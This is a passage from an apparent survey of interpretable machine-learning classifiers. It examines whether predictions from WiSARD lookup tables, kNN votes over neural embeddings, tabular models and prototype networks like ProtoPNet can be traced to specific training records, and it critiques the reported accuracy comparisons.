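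Such a picture can help a person see what the examples in a class have in common, but it cannot identify a record. The pair 110110 and 100010 gives the same six numbers as x1 and x2. De Gregorio and Giordano acknowledge in *Memory Transfer in DRASiW–like Systems* that a mental image shows how often each pixel was black but not which pixels were black together in any one training example.

In their experiment, they spread each class's black pixels at random over a set of synthetic examples, preserving the grey levels of the mental image, and then trained a new system on these examples alone. On handwritten digits with 16-bit addresses, the new system's F-measure (F1 score) was 0.929, against 0.977 for the original. The largest drop across four datasets was 7.4 percentage points. The new systems nevertheless produced exactly the same mental images as the originals, so the images cannot be used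 to tell real records from synthetic ones.

Mental images can also supply short rules. Coutinho and colleagues used the Iris data, which contain four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They encoded each measurement as three bits, one for each threshold it might pass, and compared the counts for the different species. The resulting rules use only petal width. A flower is *Iris setosa* if its petal width is at most 0.9, *Iris virginica* if it is above 1.7, and *Iris versicolor* if it is in between. These rules fit 96% of the flowers, as did a larger tree from C4.5. They are easy to read and probably more useful to a botanist than a list of 50 flowers, but they describe whole species, so every flower in the same range gets the same explanation.

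In *"Mental Images" driven classification* (2024), Coda, De Gregorio and colleagues used similar rules to change the predictions themselves. If no training example of a class has a feature value in a certain range, a rule can exclude that class before the vote. In five-fold tests on 55 datasets, the rules improved performance on 26 and made no difference on 21. The system found no rules for the other 8. Such rules complicate a trace, because a class may lose when none of its records had a certain value. That absence depends on all the training records of the class, including those that never share an address with the query.

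### The comparison with LIME

*Interpretation of Model Agnostic Classifiers via Local Mental Images* (Lima Filho, Guarisa and colleagues, 2020) compares an explanation method based on WiSARD with LIME. LIME is a post hoc method that alters an input many times, observes how a classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to find the regions that matter.

The WiSARD method, FRWI, also starts by hiding random parts of an image. It runs the classifier under study on each altered image and measures how much the output and the image have each changed. A set of rules combines these two measurements into a relevance score between 0 and 1. A variant of WiSARD then learns which visible pixels go with high relevance, and its mental image gives every pixel a degree of relevance.

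The researchers applied both methods to a WiSARD, a linear model and a random forest, using pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. FRWI scored higher than LIME, but on a measure that the researchers designed themselves. The measure depends on whether the classifier gives the same answer when shown only the marked pixels and a different one when shown only the rest, and it penalises explanations that mark a large area. LIME marked most of the image, which the researchers give as the main reason for its low scores. The formula seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it divides the sum of the first two results by their product, so the score rises when an explanation does worse on them. The study had no human participants, so its suggestion that FRWI helps people understand a classifier remains untested.

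Even if FRWI is better than LIME, it does not trace a prediction to training records. It marks pixels in the new image, and it fills its memories with altered copies of that image, not with the training records of the classifier under study. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about whether WiSARD's stored examples make good explanations.

### Tables that training adjusts

*TsetlinWiSARD* (2026) criticises bleaching because it still only memorises patterns without refining them, and proposes training the tables step by step instead. Many recent lookup-table classifiers do something similar. They can be more accurate than a table that simply counts, but their entries are much more loosely connected to individual records.

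*Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) describes an intermediate case, a system with several layers of small lookup tables. Each table reads a few outputs from the layer below, counts how often each pattern occurred with each label, and outputs the more frequent label for that pattern. With 12 inputs per table, the system correctly classified 90% of test images of handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, compared with 97% for nearest neighbours.

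A program could still list the training images in each cell of Chatterjee's last table. But with eight inputs, that table has only 256 cells for 60,000 training images, an average of 234 per cell. Chatterjee found that the outputs of the deeper tables become increasingly alike, which would crowd the images into a few cells, so the lists for most queries would probably be much longer than that. Images share a cell because they produced the same eight outputs in the layer below, so they need not look similar.

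In gradient training, the usual way to train neural networks, even this kind of list loses its meaning. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, used it to build tables that detect abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The finished tables contain only 0s and 1s and look much like WiSARD's memories. During training, though, each entry is an adjustable number W, and the inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A table with two inputs, a and b, then has the output

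output = W₀₀(1 − a)(1 − b) + W₀₁(1 − a)b + W₁₀a(1 − b) + W₁₁ab

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the four entries have weights of 8%, 2%, 72% and 18%. When the network makes an error, training adjusts all four in these proportions. The next batch adjusts them again, perhaps in the opposite direction. In WiSARD, by contrast, a record writes to only one cell in each memory.

The size and direction of each adjustment also depend on the current entries in the other tables, which earlier examples have shaped. An engineer could log every example that changed an entry, but the log might include most of the training set, and those examples would not have "filled" the entry as x1 and x2 filled theirs. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related design in which each bit in the finished table is the sign of a learned number. A barely positive number and a large positive one produce the same bit,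 so the table does not show how strongly training supported each bit.

The lookup-table networks in the ECG study make every step of a prediction by table lookup, but a cardiologist could not use the tables to find which training heartbeats had led to an alarm. The best network classified 94.41% of heartbeats correctly in patients it had not trained on, compared with 89.81% for always answering "normal". These networks also need very little energy, which matters in a pacemaker.

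### Do networks that memorise work like lookup tables?

Ordinary neural networks have no lookup tables, but they can memorize their training examples, even when the labels are random. Since random labels follow no pattern, the network might store each example separately, as a lookup table does. If so, a researcher might hope to find the entry for each record.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this idea with image-recognition networks and CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same photographs with the same random labels. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed more and more on new ones, while each became more confident in its answers. When the labels were true, disagreement stayed low on both training and new images. An earlier study, *Neural Network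 Memorization Dissection* (2019), had similarly concluded that deep networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize."

The experiment shows that the 20 networks were not all giving each new image the label of its closest training image by one shared measure of distance. If they had been, they would have agreed on the new images too. Each network could still have its own measure of distance and follow its own nearest neighbours, so the experiment leaves open whether a researcher could find useful precedents inside a single network.

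Attri and Guth also tested how many times a network must see an example before memorising it. If each example is stored separately, this number should not depend on how many unrelated examples are in the training set. WiSARD, for instance, needs to see each record only once, however many there are. In the neural networks, the number fell as the training set grew. They fitted the number of presentations needed for 95% training accuracy with the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was roughly 75,000, which gives about 59 presentations per example for a set of 3,125 images and about 36 for the full 50,000.

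The effect also appeared when Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, so examples can affect one another without sharing any visual structure. But when they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the training set, the advantage disappeared for the larger sets of random pixels, and the networks failed to memorise them completely in the time allowed. The cause is still unknown, but because the examples interact during training, a network can reproduce every label it was trained on without having a separate entry for any of them.

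## How accurate is a vote over stored examples when a neural network supplies the features?

A vote over raw pixels classifies photographs poorly. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) found that a kNN classifier comparing images pixel by pixel got 33.9% of the test images right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while a small neural network got 68.9%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs, the figures were 46.9% and 87.5%. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and most of them change if the camera moves slightly. Two photographs of the same frog can therefore differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a frog and a truck against similar backgrounds.

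An encoder can replace the pixels with an embedding in which images of the same class lie close together, and the vote then uses the embeddings. The encoder can be a network that already classifies well, with its final layer removed, or it can be trained from the start to make the vote accurate. Researchers who have tried either approach usually report little or no loss of accuracy. On short texts and small images, most of their results show a loss of no more than about one percentage point, although a few show losses of two to four points. On tables of data, such as loan records, the best systems of this kind were close to the leading methods in 2025 but are now well behind them.

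### Replacing the last layer with a vote

Su and colleagues start with a language model and train all of its layers on the task. They then run every training text through the trained model and save the output of the second-to-last layer, which is a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The average of these lists is the text's embedding. To classify a new text, the program computes its embedding, finds the five stored embeddings at the shortest straight-line distance, and returns their majority label. In early tests, using 1 to 9 neighbours gave similar results with and without distance weighting, so they chose an unweighted vote of five. They also tried decision trees and cluster centres in place of the vote.

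The tests used two tasks and three language models. ToxiGen consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote and people rated as toxic or harmless, with 6,980 for training and 940 for testing. In e-SNLI, the program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. e-SNLI has 549,361 training pairs and 9,824 test pairs.

| Task | Language model | Accuracy of the original model | Change with a kNN vote (percentage points) |
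|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART-large | 80.85% | +0.74 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa-large | 82.77% | +0.96 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5-large | 81.38% | 0.00 |
| e-SNLI | BART-large | 90.28% | +0.11 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa-large | 91.75% | −0.77 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5-large | 90.85% | −0.62 |

None of these six differences is statistically significant by the test Su and colleagues used. For ToxiGen, this is weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate, because with only 940 test statements, only a difference of about 3.4 points or more would be significant.

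For e-SNLI, the test probably misses a real loss in accuracy. It assumes that the two classifiers were scored on separate sets of sentence pairs, but both answered the same 9,824. A paired test, which considers only the cases where exactly one classifier is right, can detect smaller differences. With DeBERTa, the original model made about 810 errors and the vote made about 76 more. That difference would be significant in a paired test if the two classifiers shared at least roughly 100 errors, which they almost certainly did because they use the same embeddings. The loss is still small. Su and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the information scientist Karen Spärck Jones that only differences of 5% or more are noticeable.

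Two classifiers with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. The percentages for DeBERTa on ToxiGen imply that the original model caught 210 of the 284 toxic test statements and wrongly flagged 88 harmless ones. The kNN vote caught 194 and wrongly flagged 63. It missed 16 more toxic statements but raised 25 fewer false alarms, so it classified nine more statements correctly. A moderator who mainly wants to catch toxic statements would be worse off with the vote, despite its higher accuracy.

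Su and colleagues count significant differences in accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and report 6 out of 48 for ToxiGen and 13 out of 48 for e-SNLI. They get 48 by multiplying three language models, four replacement classifiers and four measures, but the published paper covers only three replacements, which makes 36. The fourth is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper. *Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) also tested a support vector machine, which relies on the training examples nearest the boundary between classes.

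Of the published p-values, 7 are below 0.05 for ToxiGen and 13 for e-SNLI, so the true shares are 19% and 36%, not 12.5% and 27%. The ToxiGen differences are three gains in precision and four losses in recall, while all 13 e-SNLI differences are losses. Only five of these 20 differences involve kNN, all with DeBERTa, so the kNN vote performs better than the combined count suggests.

### Why the vote agrees with the network

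An ordinary network's last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries in embedding space. Training therefore pushes the embeddings of different classes to opposite sides of a boundary, and most stored examples end up near others with the same label. When Su and colleagues divided the ToxiGen training statements into two clusters by their DeBERTa embeddings, 98% of the statements had the majority label of their cluster. In such a store, classifying a new text by its neighbours' labels gives nearly the same results as classifying it by its side of the boundary.

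The same encoder separated the training statements almost perfectly but led to errors on about 17% of the test statements. When the encoder places a test statement with the wrong class, its neighbours will often all share the wrong label, as they did for the misclassified trojan gate.

Su and colleagues also took embeddings from four larger language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, without training these models on either task. Classifiers built on the embeddings were much more accurate than the models' own answers, but the comparison favours the classifiers, which had thousands of labelled examples while the models answered without any. Fitting the replacement classifiers directly to the averaged embeddings could make them far less accurate, so the researchers first trained a logistic regression on the embeddings and used its output scores as the features. With two classes, those scores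 amount to a single number, so the nearest records are the statements with the most similar toxicity scores, whatever their subject.

### The choice of layer

The best embeddings sometimes come from a layer earlier than the second-to-last. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network with 20 convolutional layers, and ran a kNN vote on the output of each layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the vote was more accurate than the network itself at nearly every layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it was more accurate at layers up to the ninth. The middle layers gave the best results on both sets. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered far less than the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues recommend ten neighbours for CIFAR-10, as a compromise between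 accuracy and a list short enough to read.

They do not explain the drop at layer 15, but the design of ResNet18 suggests a reason. Its shortcuts copy the output of some layers past the next two and add it back in. By the usual numbering, layer 15 computes only a correction to such a copy, while layers 16 and 19 receive the complete sum. An embedding from layer 15 would then lack much of the information the network has extracted from the image.

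The builder's choice of layer also affects which stored examples a user sees. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours, many of which had little else in common with the car. The middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front and headlights, and the deepest layers retrieved a wider range of vehicles. Each list is an exact trace of the vote taken with that layer's features.

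Dong and colleagues compared the layers by their accuracy on the test images. Picking the best of 20 layers from those results favours the vote, because some layers will do well on that test set by luck. A fairer comparison would choose the layer on separate data and then test it once. The improvements on MNIST are probably not luck alone, since they appear at almost every layer, but the match on CIFAR-10 depends on picking the right layer.

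### Neighbours that repeat each other

A plain vote counts two nearly identical records twice. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, used a vote that avoids this. Their network classifies graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. After training it, they replaced its last layer with non-negative kernel regression (NNK). NNK retrieves the 50 nearest stored graphs and looks for the weighted combination of them that best reconstructs the new one. No weight may be negative, and a record that adds nothing to the reconstruction gets a weight of zero. In symbols, NNK chooses weights θᵢ ≥ 0 to minimise

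1 − 2(θ₁s₁ + … + θₖsₖ) + the sum of θᵢθⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j

Here sᵢ is the similarity between record i and the new case, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between records i and j, and a record's similarity to itself is 1. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose records A, B and C have similarities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.60 to the new case. A and B have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and C has a similarity of 0.30 to both. A plain vote gives each record a third of the weight. NNK gives A 69%, C 31% and B nothing, because B is nearly a duplicate of A and is less similar to the new case. If A and B are labelled active and C inactive, both votes predict active. If B were mislabelled as inactive, the plain vote would change to inactive and the NNK vote would stay active.

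Bolević and colleagues tested the method only on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds. With the copy of the network that had done best on held-back data, NNK was consistently more accurate than the original last layer. After 90 rounds of training, for example, it scored 82.7% against 77.9%. With the copy from the end of training, NNK was generally less accurate. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive to the quality of the embeddings, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it offers interpretability without compromising accuracy. A gain of almost five points from changing only the last layer suggests that the original layer used the embeddings poorly and was therefore an easy baseline to beat.

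### Encoders trained on other data

The encoder does not have to be trained on the stored examples. A builder can take one that someone else trained on a large collection of images, leave it unchanged, and use it to embed the labelled examples. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 86.61% accuracy on a benchmark of photographs for a plain kNN vote over embeddings from the image encoder SigLIP 2. The figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose k to maximise accuracy on the same validation images that they used for the score. It is still far above what raw pixels allow, and the only preparation was to store the embeddings of the labelled images.

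Accuracy depends on whether the encoder was trained on similar material. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares two encoders on 218 cuneiform signs. With ten neighbours, the vote was right for 7.79% of test signs when the encoder had been trained on everyday photographs and 16.29% when it had been trained on cuneiform. Increasing the number of neighbours from 1 to 20 raised the better encoder's accuracy by only about three percentage points. Even with that encoder and ten neighbours, about five in six predictions were wrong, although each could be traced exactly to the stored examples behind it.

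Researchers now often use a kNN vote to judge encoders. *Less Is More* (2026) applies it to encoders for satellite images, alongside the more common method of training a new final layer on the frozen embeddings. The two methods gave largely the same results about which training images made a better encoder. This is evidence that good embeddings help both kinds of classifier, but two methods can rank encoders the same way and still differ in accuracy.

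### Training the encoder for the vote

The systems so far used encoders trained for a different final layer or a different task. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, trained the encoder for the vote. An ordinary classification network ends with softmax, a function that converts a score for each class into a probability. Card and colleagues replaced softmax with the kernel average described earlier for the loan applicant, applied to embeddings, so the probability of a class is its share of the total weight. Each record has weight exp(−d²), where d is the distance between its embedding and that of the new case. There is no bandwidth to choose, because the encoder can learn to spread the embeddings out or draw them together.

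Comparing each example with all the others at every training step would take too long, so the program draws a small batch and predicts each example from the rest of the batch. It leaves out the example itself, which is at distance zero and would vote for its own label with the largest possible weight. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the vote assigns to the correct label, averaged over the batch.

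For example, a toxic statement might be in a batch with three others. Two are toxic, at squared distances of 0.5 and 2 from it, and one is harmless, at a squared distance of 1. Their weights are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.37, so the vote gives "toxic" a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.40. If training moves the harmless statement to a squared distance of 3, its weight falls to 0.05, the probability rises to 94%, and the loss falls to 0.06. When training ends, the program stores the embeddings of all the training examples and uses them all in each prediction.

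Card and colleagues compared this classifier with a softmax network of the same size on nine datasets, averaging over five divisions of the training data:

| Dataset | Type | Softmax | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Table | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| Covertype | Table | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Lending Club | Table | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Images | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 0.898 | 0.897 |
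| Subjectivity | Text | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Stack Overflow | Text | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| IMDB | Text | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| Amazon | Text | 0.740 | 0.738 |

The vote is less accurate in all nine rows. If the two methods were equally accurate and each row were a coin toss, this would happen once in 512 times. The loss is therefore probably real, averaging about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.15 without Covertype, where the task is to identify seven types of forest. Few users would give up the ability to trace a prediction to avoid a loss of that size. The paper describes the two methods as indistinguishable except on Covertype, which is fair for any single row, since the differences are about as small as the variation between runs.

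On images and text, the probabilities were about as reliable as those from softmax, sometimes slightly better or worse. On the three tables, their average error was 50% larger than softmax's for Adult Income and twice as large for the other two, but it never exceeded two percentage points. Each round of training took about 50% longer than with softmax.

This is the broadest of these comparisons, and it is one of the fairest because both classifiers used the same kind of encoder and the same data splits. But the networks were modest, and Card and colleagues did not aim for the best accuracy on any task. A full trace of a prediction lists every training record, although they found that the few closest records alone usually give the same label.

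### A range and a weight for every record

In NN-kNN, Ye and colleagues train the encoder and two settings for each stored record, a range and a case weight. A record's activation is close to 1 when the new case is identical to it and falls to almost 0 at the edge of its range. The program multiplies each activation by the record's case weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. The number k only sets the starting range, which is the average distance from a record to its kth neighbour. Training then adjusts each range separately.

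Suppose a loan applicant is within range of two stored records. A is an approval with an activation of 0.9 and a case weight of 0.5, and B is a refusal with an activation of 0.6 and a case weight of 1. A contributes 0.45 to approval and B contributes 0.6 to refusal, so the program refuses the loan even though A is more strongly activated. A trace would need to show the case weights, and a user might reasonably ask why B's weight is twice A's. The only explanation is that these weights reduced the errors in training.

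NN-kNN can also learn which features matter in different parts of the data. Ye and colleagues made an artificial dataset with two features, x and y, in which only x matters when it is below 100 and only y matters otherwise. With a single set of feature weights for all records, NN-kNN was at most 76.4% accurate. With four sets that each record could combine in its own way, it reached 93.2%, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary neural network. On photographs and film reviews, extra sets of weights made no significant difference, probably because the encoder had already produced suitable features.

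| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on raw pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| Small neural network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| kNN on that network's embeddings | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| NN-kNN on that network's embeddings | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| NN-kNN trained with its own encoder, 500 records per query | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN trained with its own encoder, 2,000 records per query | 67.5% | 84.1% |

On CIFAR-10, a plain vote on the trained network's embeddings scored about four points lower than the network itself, and training the encoder together with NN-kNN recovered almost all of that loss. On SVHN, the plain vote was within a point of the network, and joint training did not improve accuracy. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the network scored 37.6%, the plain vote 35.2% and the jointly trained NN-kNN 36.8%. With two levels, the plain vote (78.2%) did better than both the network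 (77.6%) and the jointly trained NN-kNN (76.3%).

These comparisons have several weaknesses. Ye and colleagues trained every model until its accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so the scores are probably too high. They say small datasets have no examples to spare for a validation set, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They also tried various settings of NN-kNN and reported the best, an advantage the other models may not have had. The networks were also weak. Those Card and colleagues used in 2019 reached almost 90% on CIFAR-10, so a match at 69% is little evidence of how NN-kNN would compare with a good image classifier.

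To save time, NN-kNN compares each new case with only a sample of the stored records, 500 or 2,000 in these tests. The trace can therefore omit a very similar record that was not in the sample. If the program draws a new sample for every query, the same photograph could also get a different trace the next time.

Even the most strongly activated records may not have the predicted label. In one of the paper's examples, NN-kNN classified a film review as neutral, but the top two records on its list were a negative review and a positive one, and the list included no neutral review to support the prediction. Ye and colleagues interpret such conflicting records as a sign that the model is unsure, which may be useful to know.

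### Tables of data

For years, the most accurate methods for tabular data were collections of decision trees, whose predictions can trace back to hundreds of records. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) describes an alternative, ModernNCA, which learns an embedding for each row of a table and predicts with an average of the stored labels, weighted by distance. It uses a random subset of the rows in training and all of them in prediction. Its design is almost the same as that of Card and colleagues, and its predictions can be traced in the same way.

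*MultiTab* (2025) ranks ModernNCA among the best models in a comparison on 196 datasets. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, gives each method an Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. ModernNCA had a rating of 1,435, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, a leading tree method, and 1,569 for the neural network RealMLP. These ratings are for each method after tuning and averaging several versions of the model.

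The leaderboard looked different by the autumn of 2026, when Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduced it with 99 entries and 51 datasets. The win rate here is the average share of the other entries that a method beats:

| Method | Elo | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 94.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned, several versions averaged | 1,411 | 61.6% |
| ModernNCA, tuned, several versions averaged | 1,368 | 57.1% |
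| ModernNCA, tuned, single version | 1,340 | 54.2% |
| ModernNCA, default settings | 1,242 | 43.5% |
| kNN, tuned, several versions averaged | 993 | 19.7% |
| kNN, default settings | 631 | 3.5% |

The learned embedding makes a large difference, since ModernNCA does far better than plain kNN even without tuning. But the overall figures overstate how well it classifies, because they include 13 datasets on which the task is to predict a number, and ModernNCA beat LightGBM on those. On the 38 classification datasets alone, the win rates work out at about 53% for ModernNCA and 61% for LightGBM. Averaging several versions of ModernNCA improves accuracy slightly but makes a prediction harder to trace, because each version has its own embedding and its own weights for the stored rows.

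Both methods are now far behind the leading tabular foundation models. Such a model is trained in advance on a great many other tables, often artificial ones. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that even the best tuned trees and ordinary networks rank more than 300 Elo points below every version of the Kumo model. Choosing a vote with an exact trace therefore now means giving up a good deal of accuracy on tables.

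Some of these models retrieve stored records. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) describes TabPFN-kNN, which finds the nearest training rows for each new case and passes them to a foundation model. A program can list the rows used for each prediction. But the model combines them through many layers of computation instead of counting their labels, so the rows have no weights that add up to the prediction.

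Tabular foundation models may differ less from a vote than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that such models, despite their different designs, "implement simple similarity-based readouts". The last stage of the computation seems to compare the new row with the labelled ones, much as a kernel average does. If researchers could extract those similarities and show that they reproduce the predictions exactly, predictions from the most accurate models for tables could also be traced to labelled rows. Until then, a list of the rows most similar to the new one inside such a model is a post hoc explanation.

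## Can a few prototypes stand in for the stored examples?

Most of the classifiers described so far keep all their training examples. A prototype model keeps far fewer points, each standing for many examples, and bases every prediction on those, so the list behind a prediction can be short enough to read. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, point out that researchers use the word "prototype" in several senses, and only some prototypes can be traced to actual records.

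### Three kinds of prototype

The lender in the earlier example refused applicants B (3, 5), C (6, 3) and E (8, 3) and approved A (2, 3) and D (3, 7). Suppose the lender now keeps one prototype for refusals and one for approvals, and gives each new applicant the label of the nearer one. There are three ways to make the refusal prototype:

| Kind of prototype | Refusal prototype | What a trace can list |
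|---|---|---|
| A record chosen from the data | C (6, 3) | C |
| The centre of a cluster | (5.67, 3.67) | B, C and E, each with a weight of 1/3 |
| A vector learned by gradient descent | Wherever training leaves it | No exact list |

C is the natural choice to represent the refusals because it has the smallest total distance to the others. If A represents the approvals, the lender approves the new applicant at (3, 3), who is 1 away from A and 3 away from C. Both prototypes are real applicants, and the prediction used no other records. But the choice of C depended on B and E, which the trace omits.

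The refusal centre is the average of the three refusals and matches no applicant. The new applicant is 3.33 from it and 2.5 from the approval centre, so the lender again approves the loan. Without E, the refusal centre would move to (4.5, 4) and the applicant would be equally far from both centres. Even the most distant refusal affects the result, so a complete trace has to include every member of both clusters.

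A learned prototype starts at an arbitrary point, and gradient descent shifts it after each batch of examples. Like an entry in a lookup table trained this way, it can't be traced to an exact list of training examples.

### Two or three centres for a whole training set

Su and colleagues tested cluster centres as another replacement for a language model's last layer. Their method, L-means, divides the stored embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and labels each cluster by the majority of its members. A new text gets the label of the nearest centre. ToxiGen, the set of toxic and harmless statements, needs two centres, and e-SNLI, the set of sentence pairs, needs three. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were these:

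| Language model | ToxiGen | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | −0.96 | −2.82 |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.53 | −0.84 |
| Flan-T5-large | −0.21 | −0.12 |

The largest loss is about 277 extra errors on 9,824 sentence pairs, on top of about 955 by the original model. The other losses are all below one point. They are small partly because the points equally far from two centres form a flat boundary, like those of the original last layer, so L-means only shifts the boundary slightly.

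Su and colleagues write that L-means reduces the training set to "2-3 examples", but these are cluster centres, which are averages of embeddings. They acknowledge that a program cannot show the centres to a user directly, so it has to show members of the cluster instead. With DeBERTa's embeddings, one ToxiGen cluster contains 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless statements, and the other contains 5,154 harmless and 26 toxic ones. Every "toxic" prediction, whether for a violent threat or a borderline joke, therefore has the same full list of 1,800 statements, 92.8% of them toxic. Su and colleagues suggest showing only the most central members, but these are also the same for every prediction in the cluster, so a program can select them in advance.

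Such an explanation is useful for checking the model as a whole. It shows what the encoder treats as typical of each class, and the 155 statements in the wrong cluster are good candidates for a label check. The explanation is much less useful to someone whose comment the program has flagged, because the comment only determines which of two lists they see, and a wrong prediction comes with the same list as a right one. Adding the comment's distance from the centre would help a little by showing when a comment was unusual.

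Disputing individual records would also have almost no chance of changing a prediction. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training records whose removal would change a prediction. On e-SNLI, the median size of these sets was 140,523 records for L-means and 77.5 for the kNN vote.

### Prototypes learned together with the encoder

Li and colleagues built a network that learns its prototypes and its encoder at the same time. For handwritten digits, the encoder compresses an image of 784 pixels into an embedding of 40 numbers, and a decoder produces an approximate copy of the image from them. A prototype layer between the encoder and the final scores holds 15 prototypes, each a learned vector of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the new image's embedding to each one. The network multiplies these distances by learned weights to get a score for each digit, and softmax turns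 the scores into probabilities.

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

loss = E + 0.05R + 0.05R₁ + 0.05R₂

E penalises wrong classifications, and R penalises differences between each image and its redrawn version. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training embedding, so minimising it pulls prototypes towards real data. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training embedding to the nearest prototype, so minimising it spreads the prototypes over the data.

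Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with training examples at 1, 2 and 9 and prototypes at 1 and 4. R₁ is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and R₂ is (0 + 1 + 25)/3 = 8.67. If the second prototype moves from 4 to 9, R₁ falls to 0 and R₂ to 0.33. Li and colleagues tested the two terms on pictures of cars from 11 angles. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes were nearly identical and the set did not cover the data.

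The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, and an ordinary network of similar size scored 99.23%. On the cars, the scores were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one test image out of 154.

Li and colleagues also publish the distances and weights for one handwritten 6. The three prototypes that look like sixes are the closest, at 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, and the others are all at 0.70 or more. Multiplying the distances by the weights shows that the three sixes lower the score for 6 by 9.2, while the other 12 prototypes together raise it by 33.6. The total is about 24, compared with about 10 for the runner-up, 0. The weights penalise each digit for the image's distance from that digit's own prototypes, and 6 wins largely because it has the smallest penalty. A full explanation would therefore need all 15 prototypes and their weights.

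The 15 prototypes are learned vectors, not training records. The decoder draws a picture of each one, and R₁ keeps them close to real embeddings, but the prediction uses the learned vectors. Li and colleagues say only that their model allows users to "partially trace the path of classification".

### Replacing a prototype with a training patch

The decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training images are natural photographs. In response, *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which has no decoder and takes its pictures from the training images. Its prototypes also represent parts of an image, such as a bird's head, instead of whole images.

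Their main test used photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. The encoder turns each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 embeddings. The network compares every prototype with all 49 positions and converts each distance d into a similarity score:

similarity = log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)]

ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight for each species, and adds up the results for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype.

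Training has three stages, which the builder can repeat:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes. One term in the loss pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from any training photograph of the same species.
3. With the encoder and prototypes fixed, the program adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to species.

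*Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) explains that the second stage lets researchers trace a prototype back to an actual patch in the training images. This is correct for the vector itself, because after the replacement, the vector used in the prediction is exactly the embedding of that patch.

But the picture shows only one of the many training photographs that influenced the prediction. Before the replacement, photographs of every species had moved the prototype to the position where this patch was the nearest. After it, the third stage fitted the prototype's weights to the whole training set. The birds dataset has about 30 training photographs per species, and a species' ten prototypes can come from at most ten of them. At least 20 photographs of each species therefore never appear in an explanation, although they helped to train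 the encoder, the prototypes and the weights. If someone deleted the displayed photograph and repeated the second stage, another patch would replace the one shown, perhaps with little effect on the predictions.

Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be more than 13.9 points. Even the strong match on the woodpecker's head was worth only 6.5 points, so the guarantee covers only very clear cases.

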